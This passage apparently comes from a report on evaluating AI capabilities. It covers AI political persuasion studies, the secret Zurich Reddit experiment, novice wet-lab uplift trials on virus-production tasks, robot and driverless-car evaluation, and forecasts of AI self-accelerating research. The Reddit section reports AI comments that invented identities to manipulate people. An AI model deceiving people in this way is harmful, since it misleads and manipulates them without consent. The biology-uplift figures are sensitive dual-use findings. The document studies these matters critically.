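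The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, but with so few combinations the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible. The comparison of strategies is more convincing. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures (16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all of them). Conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but got signatures mainly from existing supporters. Opinion scores are therefore weak evidence of whether AI can increase turnout.

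In the 2026 study with professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by 7 pence. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI conversation nor the canvasser conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

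### Why the effects may not carry over

Canvassers normally talk to strangers who have not agreed to listen. In the experiments, researchers pay people to listen, and in the debater study the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, a senior author on the election study, points out that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them.

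The participants also know they are in a study, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that in the election experiments they knew the AI would try to persuade them. Some may report a change of mind because they think the researchers want one. But people are unlikely to keep doing this for months, so the small effect that remained in September 2026 is evidence of some real persuasion.

In these experiments, no opponent replies to the AI. In an election, a rival campaign could answer the AI's claims, use its own chatbot or attack the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who saw ChatGPT as politically biased were harder to persuade, so a rival could try to weaken a campaign's chatbot by calling it biased.

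### The price of attention

Attention costs money, so it belongs in any estimate of what AI persuasion can achieve. The basic calculation is

cost per person persuaded = (cost of getting attention + cost of running the AI) / effect,

with the effect written as a fraction. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with a chatbot about a political issue. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the AI added about 5 cents. In an earlier survey experiment, a conversation had raised support for a policy by about 5 points a month later, so the cost per person persuaded was $3.68/0.05, or about $74. Attention made up nearly 99% of it.

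| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The chatbots look cheaper only because the table treats the two methods differently. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the team used the lowest, 1%, for the video and assumed chatbots would keep their whole effect. If both kept 14%, the video would cost about $7 per person persuaded and the chatbots between $340 and $530. People who choose to talk with a chatbot may well pay more attention than people waiting for a video to end, so chatbots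 probably keep more of their effect. But to cost the same, they would need to keep a share about 50 to 75 times as large as the video's.

Reaching enough people is also difficult. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the reward, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to half of all American adults would persuade about 57,000 people. These figures apply to a campaign that has to find its own audience. A company whose chatbot already talks with millions of people about politics would spend almost nothing to reach them, and none of these experiments measures how persuasive it could be.

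### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid the artificial setting by running their experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people already argue. Users post an opinion and invite others to change it. They award a symbol called a delta to any comment that does, and researchers can use these deltas to measure persuasion.

Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that the team posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content before posting it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than a thousand comments. In some, the AI claimed to be a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives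 Matter. For some replies, the team had a language model infer the user's age, gender and politics from earlier posts. Neither the users nor the moderators knew about the experiment.

The team reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. This is weak evidence about AI's skill at argument because the human comments came from whoever chose to reply, including people who wrote a single careless line. Some of the AI's success may also have come from the experiences it invented.

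The team told the moderators about the experiment after it had ended. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes an email in which the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment in April 2025. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company prepared legal demands against the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

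Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval of the study, although the lead researcher received a warning. The university then promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such projects. The researchers decided not to publish their results.

### Consent, deception and debriefing

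Research ethics allows some deception. In the petition study, the AI had instructions to hide its aim of persuading people, but the participants had agreed to be in a study, could leave at any time, and received an explanation (a debriefing) afterwards. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), researchers also told participants afterwards if they had not been talking to humans. The Reddit users had no chance to refuse beforehand, and a public announcement weeks later could not reach everyone who had read the comments.

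Those readers are third parties, whom consent forms seldom cover. An assault survivor might have read an invented account of an assault and taken it seriously. Regular users also had less reason to trust that they were talking with people. Approved studies can affect outsiders too. The petition study added real signatures to real campaigns, although the people who signed knew what they were signing.

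The best argument for the Zurich team is that others can run the same operation secretly and will never report what they learn. The public needs to know how well such operations work, and asking for consent might change the behaviour under study. Users of this forum had also invited strangers to try to change their minds, so one more argument added little risk.

The argument against the experiment is that people are entitled to decide whether to take part in research, particularly when its purpose is to influence them. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the study unethical without reservation. The deception also went further than the research question required, since a team can test AI arguments without inventing a history of abuse.

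The case against seems stronger, partly because evidence suggests the researchers didn't need to hide the AI. In the 2025 cost study, Chen and colleagues had one chatbot say it was an AI and another say it was a human, and the two were equally persuasive. Forum users who dislike AI might react differently from paid volunteers. The Zurich team could have tested this by asking the moderators to invite users to opt in, then comparing their responses with those in ordinary surveys.

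### What researchers can do instead

The cheapest substitute is a simulated audience. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested whether models could change the opinion of an AI "voter", which was always OpenAI's o4-mini. Nearly all the models succeeded more than half the time. Nobody can be harmed in such a test, and a developer can run thousands of conversations overnight. But the result mainly shows how easily o4-mini changes its answer. Unlike a human voter, o4-mini has no loyalties, does not get bored and cannot leave the conversation. Researchers could check a simulated audience by having it repeat experiments whose effects on people are already known. They should give its scores little weight until it reproduces those effects, including the reversal between Claude and GPT-5 under different instructions.

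Researchers can use old forum threads to study real opinions without running a live experiment. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the moderators of r/changemyview pointed out that OpenAI had used the forum's data without experimenting on people without their consent. A model writes a new reply to an old post, and evaluators compare it with the human replies. The person who wrote the post never sees the new reply, so the evaluators can only judge how persuasive it seems. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that such judgments rarely match a message's actual effect. The old threads may also be in the model's training data.

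Experiments on harmless topics can still test persuasion on real people. Researchers can have an AI correct a misconception about economics, for example, which leaves people better informed if it succeeds. In the debater study, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. Results on harmless topics may therefore carry over to harmful ones better than one would expect, given that true claims might seem easier to defend than false ones. Results are less likely to carry over from subjects people rarely think about to subjects they care about deeply. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4's advantage was no longer statistically significant on the topics where opinions were strongest.

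Donations and petitions are the best of the permitted measures, because people give up something real and can still consent. But the stakes are small. Someone who gives away 20 pence of a bonus they received minutes earlier may not change their vote or donate from their own salary.

Researchers can also study campaigns that would happen anyway. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. A campaign could measure the effect by leaving out a random part of its contact list, but the effect may be too small to detect. If a lasting effect of 5 points shrinks to 14% of its size, or 0.7 points, detecting it in a vote split about evenly would take roughly 80,000 people in each group. If only one person in a hundred starts a conversation, the average effect across the list is far smaller still, and even a national campaign might have too few voters to detect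 it.

In a more practical design, researchers would advertise a chatbot publicly, ask respondents for consent, and randomly assign them to a persuasive or a neutral conversation. Detecting a 5-point effect would take only about 1,600 people per group. Participants would still know they were in a study, but they would have come because an advertisement interested them, and the researchers would learn how much they had to spend to attract them.

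## Measuring physical skill and hands-on know-how

Most tests of practical skill are written, because a question costs far less than a laboratory or a robot. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins described a case in which written knowledge was not enough. He followed seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian laboratory had announced the laser in 1970, and journals soon published articles about it. Nobody Collins interviewed had built a working one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or sent someone to work there. Physicists twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and they failed both times.

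In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave an example of what the articles left out. A physicist who had only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a long wire up to the laser. The long wire resisted sudden changes in current too strongly for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw the capacitor held close to the laser on a metal frame and copied the arrangement.

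Some of this knowledge could be written down. The problem with the wire, for example, took only a sentence to explain once somebody had noticed it. But some physicists withheld details from rivals, and others didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory failed to machine its electrodes to the precise shape that the designers seemed to require, while another built a working laser with roughly filed electrodes and a third built one with lengths of banister rail. A model trained on articles like these would have the same gaps, whatever the reason for them.

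Collins could easily tell who had the skill to build a laser, because the laser either worked or didn't. With AI, we have to distinguish several skills. A model might answer questions about lasers well but fail to guide a physicist in building one that works, and neither ability would mean that it could control a robot that builds one.

### A written test of laboratory know-how

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025, is meant to measure practical knowledge with written questions. Virologists wrote its 279 questions about laboratory methods and experiments that went wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of them require images. Beam's developers used only the other 107, so their results leave out the questions closest to looking at a real experiment.

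*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) reports how people with no scientific background did on VCT questions. With only the internet, they scored 5.1%. With AI models as well, they scored 27.7%, more than the 22.2% that experts scored without AI. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of the time, had beaten 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

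The percentages are low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer must select all the true ones and no others. Someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time would get only 24% of five-statement questions right. The novice scores come from just ten people, who each answered many questions.

### Novices in a real laboratory

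*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage carried over to hands-on work. Earlier laboratory studies, such as a Los Alamos pilot (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025), had been small or short. The new trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

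The team gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group completed all three, compared with five in the internet group. The table shows this result alongside the VCT scores and the forecasts that Parry, Williams and colleagues collected before anyone knew the outcome (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

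| Measure | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT score, novices | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Median forecast for the trial | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial: all three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Trial: cell culture task alone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |

Too few people finished the trial to show that AI was useless. The results are compatible with AI either more than doubling the completion rate or cutting it by three-quarters. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual completion rate, detecting a doubling with 80% power would take about 320 people per group.

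Other measures suggest a modest benefit. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps, and the group finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

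### How far the written scores predicted the trial

The written scores poorly predicted how much AI would help in the laboratory. AI raised novices' VCT scores more than fivefold, while the trial's results make even a threefold improvement unlikely. The comparison is rough because the two studies had different participants and a VCT question is much shorter than a laboratory task. A better test would be to run trials with several models and check whether those with higher VCT scores helped people more.

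Experts also overestimated how well beginners would do. Parry and colleagues surveyed 17 virologists, whose median forecasts were 30% without AI and 40% with it. The 30 superforecasters were closer, at 8% and 16%. These groups are too small to show that superforecasters are better at this kind of prediction, but the virologists' forecasts suggest that people with a practical skill may underestimate how hard it is for beginners.

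Hong and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Some participants may also have used AI badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, but those who used AI more did not clearly do better on the cell culture task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits Collins's finding that people learn some things by seeing them done.

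The models also often gave participants incorrect advice, according to a study of their conversations reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), so missing tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. These errors are less surprising given that, in the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI still got almost three-quarters of the VCT questions wrong, even though models could outscore experts. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial probably understates how much a novice could gain from AI now.

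The UK AI Security Institute has reported larger effects. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. Writing a plan is more like taking the VCT than carrying out the plan, which may explain part of the difference. The institute also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Showing uplift requires a comparison group, because more than half of Active Site's internet group succeeded at cell culture without AI.

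Trials like this cost less than one might expect, but they are slow. METR (2026) puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another written biology test. The trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. METR suggests running about two trials a year to check the benchmarks, which developers can still run on every new model.

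Benchmarks can also test parts of laboratory work that don't require manual skill. BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026 in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, asks AI agents to interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks, including the ambiguous images and failed experiments that published articles tend to leave out. But somebody else has already done the experiments, so the test can't show whether an agent could help a beginner do them.

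### Why robots are hard to test

Having a robot do the work removes the uncertainty about how well a person follows advice. However, every attempt takes time, and someone usually has to put the objects back. If each attempt and reset took five minutes, one robot would need about 68 working weeks to make the 32,800 attempts that Chen and colleagues used to test Codex on HumanEval.

The attempts are also hard to repeat exactly. Grippers and joints wear, the light changes, and an object may end up a centimetre from where it was before. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) add in *RoboArena* that robots of the same model differ because of how they were manufactured. Two laboratories can therefore get different results from the same policy, the AI model that controls a robot.

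The usual solution is to control the tasks and setting as tightly as possible, but this limits the number of tasks. Atreya and colleagues describe a typical evaluation with 17 tasks and 44 attempts per policy. If a policy succeeds in half of 44 attempts, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. A good score is also weak evidence of how well the policy would work in other kitchens or workshops, which matters more now that developers want one policy to work anywhere.

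Simulators make testing fast and repeatable because a computer can run thousands of attempts at once from exactly the same starting position. But a simulator only approximates friction, lighting and the way soft objects bend, and a policy's simulated results sometimes differ from its real ones. As with the business simulations, developers need real tests to check whether the simulated rankings hold in the real world, and they have to repeat those tests for each new kind of task.

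### RoboArena's paired comparisons

RoboArena lets the conditions vary and compares policies two at a time. Seven universities took part in the original study, all using the same design of robot arm, mounted on a movable table with cameras. For each comparison, a central computer picks two policies at random without revealing their names. The evaluator arranges some objects, writes an instruction, and runs the policies one after the other from starting positions that match as closely as possible. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, says which did better and explains why.

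Differences between laboratories matter much less in this design, because both policies in a pair face the same robot, room and task. Laboratories also have a reason to take part, because for every comparison they run, they earn one for their own policies.

A win on one task may mean more than a win on another, so a simple Elo-style rating wastes some information. RoboArena's ranking method also estimates how hard the tasks are. In simplified form, it calculates

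chance that A is preferred = (chance that A succeeds) × (chance that B fails).

Suppose policy A succeeds at a task 60% of the time and policy B succeeds 40% of the time. A alone succeeds in 36% of comparisons and B alone in 16%, so the results soon show which is better. On a task so hard that they succeed 3% and 2% of the time, those shares fall to about 2.9% and 1.9%. Both policies fail in most of these comparisons, which therefore don't help rank them. The full method also allows for policies that are unusually good or bad at certain kinds of task.

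Atreya and colleagues collected 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. To check RoboArena's ranking, they also had evaluators run the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 attempts in all, and ranked all seven by average progress. RoboArena's ranking matched this fuller one better than the conventional evaluation did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. The check favours RoboArena somewhat, because its comparisons used the same tasks and evaluators as the fuller ranking, while the conventional evaluation used different ones.

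A ranking also doesn't show how good the best policy is, since that policy could beat every rival and still drop half of what it picks up. The progress scores are therefore needed too. Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but preferred the one that moved more quickly or confidently, which suggests that neither measure is enough alone. The evaluators chose tasks that a single arm on a table could attempt, so the results provide little evidence about skill at plumbing or repairing a machine. RoboArena is also poorly suited to testing whether a particular change, such as moving the camera, causes a policy to fail, because evaluators can change anything between comparisons.

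### Driving records and rare accidents

A few hundred attempts can be enough to rank robots, but not to show that a robot is safe. A robot that broke something in 3% of attempts would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 attempts without an accident. The problem is far worse for self-driving cars, whose most serious failures are extremely rare, so the main evidence comes from records of how they perform in ordinary use.

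Take a human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a past US average. If a driverless car had the same rate r, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the car is no worse, it must drive far enough without a death for this chance to fall to 5%:

n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles.

A single death during those miles would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes many more miles. If its true death rate were 20% lower than theirs, a test at the 5% level would need about 13 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

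Less severe crashes are more common, so researchers can detect a difference in their rate sooner. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its crash rates on surface streets in five areas with estimates for human drivers in the same places, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault (Waymo, 2026). By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles there without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 55 (95%) fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over that distance, and 357 (82%) fewer in which an airbag deployed.

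By those figures, Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance in the number of Waymo's crashes, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. This is strong evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes than the average driver in the places compared, but much weaker evidence about deaths, which are only a small part of the serious category. The total distance is close to the 275 million miles in the calculation, but that calculation assumes a record with no deaths and uses a national death rate, which is not the right comparison for taxis in five urban areas.

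The comparison also depends on the human estimate, which Waymo calculated itself. That estimate is an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it is a lower standard than the record of a sober professional. The miles come from several versions of the software, so a recent update could have made the cars worse without changing the total much. And the results may not hold in places with heavy snow, because the cars would get little experience of it in any of the five areas.

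Few other physical skills have records as good as those for driving. Police and insurers have counted human crashes for decades, but nobody keeps a comparable count of botched repairs or ruined experiments. To evaluate a repair robot this way, a developer would first have to record how often human mechanics make mistakes. The developer would also have to put the robot to work before knowing how safe it was. Driverless car companies did this too, although they started with a human in the driver's seat.

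## What forecasts infer about skills nobody has measured

Forecasters need a value for every skill that affects their result, including skills that nobody has measured. Leaving one out means assuming that it doesn't matter or that it improves along with everything else. Research judgment is one such skill, and forecasts of how fast AI could speed up its own development depend heavily on it.

### One fast step and one slow one

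Suppose implementation, such as writing code and running experiments, takes 70% of a research team's time, and judgment takes the other 30%. Then

speedup = 1 / (0.7/a + 0.3/b),

where a is how many times faster implementation becomes and b is the same for judgment. If AI makes implementation ten times faster and judgment doesn't change, a project takes 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37 of its original time, so research runs about 2.7 times faster. If judgment also doubles in speed, the project takes 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22 of its original time, and research runs about 4.5 times faster.

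If judgment got no faster, research could speed up by a factor of at most 3.3, even with instant implementation. Doubling the speed of judgment would make research 18% faster if implementation had not changed, but 68% faster if implementation were already ten times faster. As AI gets better at the implementation work that benchmarks cover, forecasts therefore depend more on its unmeasured judgment.

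Judgment can also improve without getting faster. If wiser choices halved the number of experiments and decisions a project needed, both parts would shrink, and research with implementation ten times faster would run 5.4 times faster overall. Better choices also save computing time, which faster coding does not reduce and the example leaves out.

### Guesses about taste

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Its *Takeoff Forecast* separates coding from research taste. The forecast's "superhuman coder" is an AI that a company could run on 5% of its computing power, with 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers and each agent coding 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The definition covers carrying out experiments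 but not thinking of them or deciding which to run first.

The forecasters estimated how long the next steps would take by guessing how long human researchers would need without AI, then shortening that time to account for an assumed speedup. With their median values, each doubling of the speedup took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents a new model from the same group, the AI Futures Project, that gives taste a larger role. In this model, automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, and automated taste gets more value from each experiment. The forecasters also ask whether a "taste-only singularity" would occur, in which, once AI does all AI research, better taste would make each doubling of the speedup take less time than the last, even without better coding or more computing.

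The answer depends on how much more value top researchers get from an experiment than median researchers do, how quickly AI's research taste improves, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Nobody had measured how quickly AI's taste improves, so the forecasters looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures and assumed taste would improve similarly.

With the median values of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, each doubling took 1.2 times as long as the last if only taste was improving, compared with 0.7 times in AI 2027. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 19 months at a ratio of 0.7 and about 13 years at a ratio of 1.2. Growth in computing would shorten the second period, and limits to intelligence could lengthen both. Across Lifland's range of uncertainty, doublings sped up in 38% of simulations. The forecasters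 acknowledged that many of the model's values were intuitive guesses.

Some forecasts avoid guessing at research taste by combining it with software engineering. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does this, which makes its model easier to check. But according to the note, superhuman taste could make progress after automation faster than the model predicts.

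### Replacing the guess with TasteVal's trend

The AI Futures Model requires an estimate of how much taste improves as general capability rises. Jaffe and Sherburn measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. On TasteVal, where models direct experiments and a separate agent does the coding, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo is another of the model's developers, and his August 2026 parameters implied a doubling about every 8 points. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced his rate with theirs and ran 10,000 simulations.

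| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points per doubling of taste | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Changing one number about taste therefore moves the median by more than a year and a half. But the 95% interval for the new number runs from 3.1 to 8.8, so the measurement does not rule out the guess it replaced. Before GPT-5.2, a doubling took 15.7 points, which is much slower than Kokotajlo's guess. Some of the change may also come from how the compute multiplier behaves near the expert level. Jaffe and Sherburn call the results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

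The substitution assumes that the compute multiplier grows by the same factor per ECI point in frontier AI research as on TasteVal. This could hold even if every model's multiplier were half as high in a leading laboratory as on the test, because the growth rate would be the same. The substitution overstates growth if newer models improve mainly at the kind of research TasteVal contains, with one processor, one experiment at a time and a reliable score within minutes. It could also understate growth, because leading laboratories run many experiments at once, and Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier probably grows faster under those conditions.

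They also had to assume that skill at choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't test, improves as fast as skill at designing experiments. Suppose instead that it doesn't improve, and that overall taste is the geometric mean of the two skills (the square root of their product). Taste would then double every 9.2 points instead of every 4.6. That is slower than Kokotajlo's guess, so the same measurement would make a taste-only singularity *less* likely. If taste is the product of the two skills, it still doubles every 4.6 points, even with no improvement in choosing problems. Nobody has data that would show which formula is closer to the truth.

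The result is more conditional in a second model, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. They calculated that AI progress could sustain itself if research effort rose by more than about 0.154 (in logarithmic units) per ECI point, and estimated the actual rise at about 0.09, leaving taste out. Jaffe and Sherburn's trend can add as much as 0.151 (ln 2/4.6) to that. If AI directs all experiments and no research money goes to people, progress sustains itself across most of the plausible range for the return to better researchers, which is also uncertain. If a third of the money still goes to people, this happens only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

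### Working backwards from the pace of progress

Forecasters can also infer how much taste AI must have from the overall speed of research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) did this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. They converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

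The team then kept only the simulations that matched the new figure. In the median one, AI had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent growth in taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

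The estimate of AI's taste in these simulations is inferred from overall speed, which could have other causes. In the example with 70% implementation, making implementation 2.4 times faster would produce a 1.7-fold speedup without any change in judgment. In a laboratory that also has to wait for computing, implementation would have to speed up more to have the same effect, but researchers still couldn't tell from the overall speedup how much came from taste. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for their model's error and reached no strong conclusion.

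Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence for the speedup either. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more computing. A twofold speedup rules out the most pessimistic views of how much limited computing holds research back, but computing could still become a bottleneck later. Research taste would be especially valuable then, because it determines how much a laboratory learns from each experiment it can run.

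### Scores that rise together

The best argument for inferring unmeasured skills from measured ones is that scores on very different benchmarks rise together, which is why the ECI can summarise them in one number. According to Epoch AI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon was also highly correlated with the ECI before METR's enlarged task set saturated.

The two explanations for this pattern lead to opposite predictions about a skill nobody measures. If a general ability drives the scores, the unmeasured skill should improve too. If developers instead improve each subject separately, for example by buying training data for it, they have little reason to work on a skill that no published score reflects.

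Tests on unfamiliar material give some support to the first explanation. Models have improved at puzzles from a game whose name Epoch AI keeps secret, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. They also do nearly as well on MirrorCode's rebuilding tasks in languages with little training data as in common ones. But these tasks have checkable answers, and on EBR-bench, where a model repeatedly plays a long strategic board game, models have improved little or not at all with practice.

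The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Any two skills that improve over time will be correlated across models from different years, even if the skills are unrelated. The benchmarks in an index are also mostly ones that researchers could score easily, so a correlation among them doesn't show whether skills that are harder to score are improving too.

A better test is to compare models released at about the same time and see whether those that lead on measured skills also lead on a hard-to-measure one. TASTE provides a rough version of this test. Models that lead on agent tests scored near chance on it, so a high score on agent tests doesn't guarantee measurable skill at judging proposals. But TASTE is too imprecise to show that the two abilities are unrelated.

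### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but object that most evaluations of AI's ability to improve itself use tasks with easily checked results. In their first open-ended tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote.

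Wei claims that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify. If so, such a gap could grow. Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

The rejected papers are good evidence of a gap but weak evidence that it is growing, because that would take at least two measurements. Accept-or-reject verdicts also hide any improvement in papers that remain below the standard. Naam offers evidence that, from June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% success inside the company grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This challenges Jaffe and Sherburn's assumption more directly than a low score at one date would. But OpenAI's shift towards delegating harder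 work could explain some of the slower growth.

The best reply to Kapoor and colleagues is an experiment in which Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, though they did not intend it as a response. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0, the compute multiplier rose eightfold with the score visible and 9.5-fold without it. Removing the score roughly halved each model's multiplier but did not noticeably slow the improvement. If that pattern holds, withholding the score sets models back by about one doubling, or three months at the recent rate.

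Both sides could cite these results as support. The absolute difference in the multiplier between the two conditions grew about sevenfold, from 0.08 to 0.58, which looks like a widening gap. But the ratio, which is what matters in a model based on doubling times, hardly changed. Kapoor and colleagues do not define the gap precisely enough to show whether they mean the difference or the ratio.

The reply covers only a small part of open-ended research. It comes from two models and four tasks, and for each model the true handicap could plausibly have been anywhere from almost nothing to a loss of more than 80%. The models also knew what problem to solve and that a hidden score existed, while the agents in Kapoor and colleagues' study had to produce work that experts would accept as research. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. If their reviewers also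 grade the quality of rejected papers, the results could show how fast open-ended research improves and whether it is falling further behind verifiable work.
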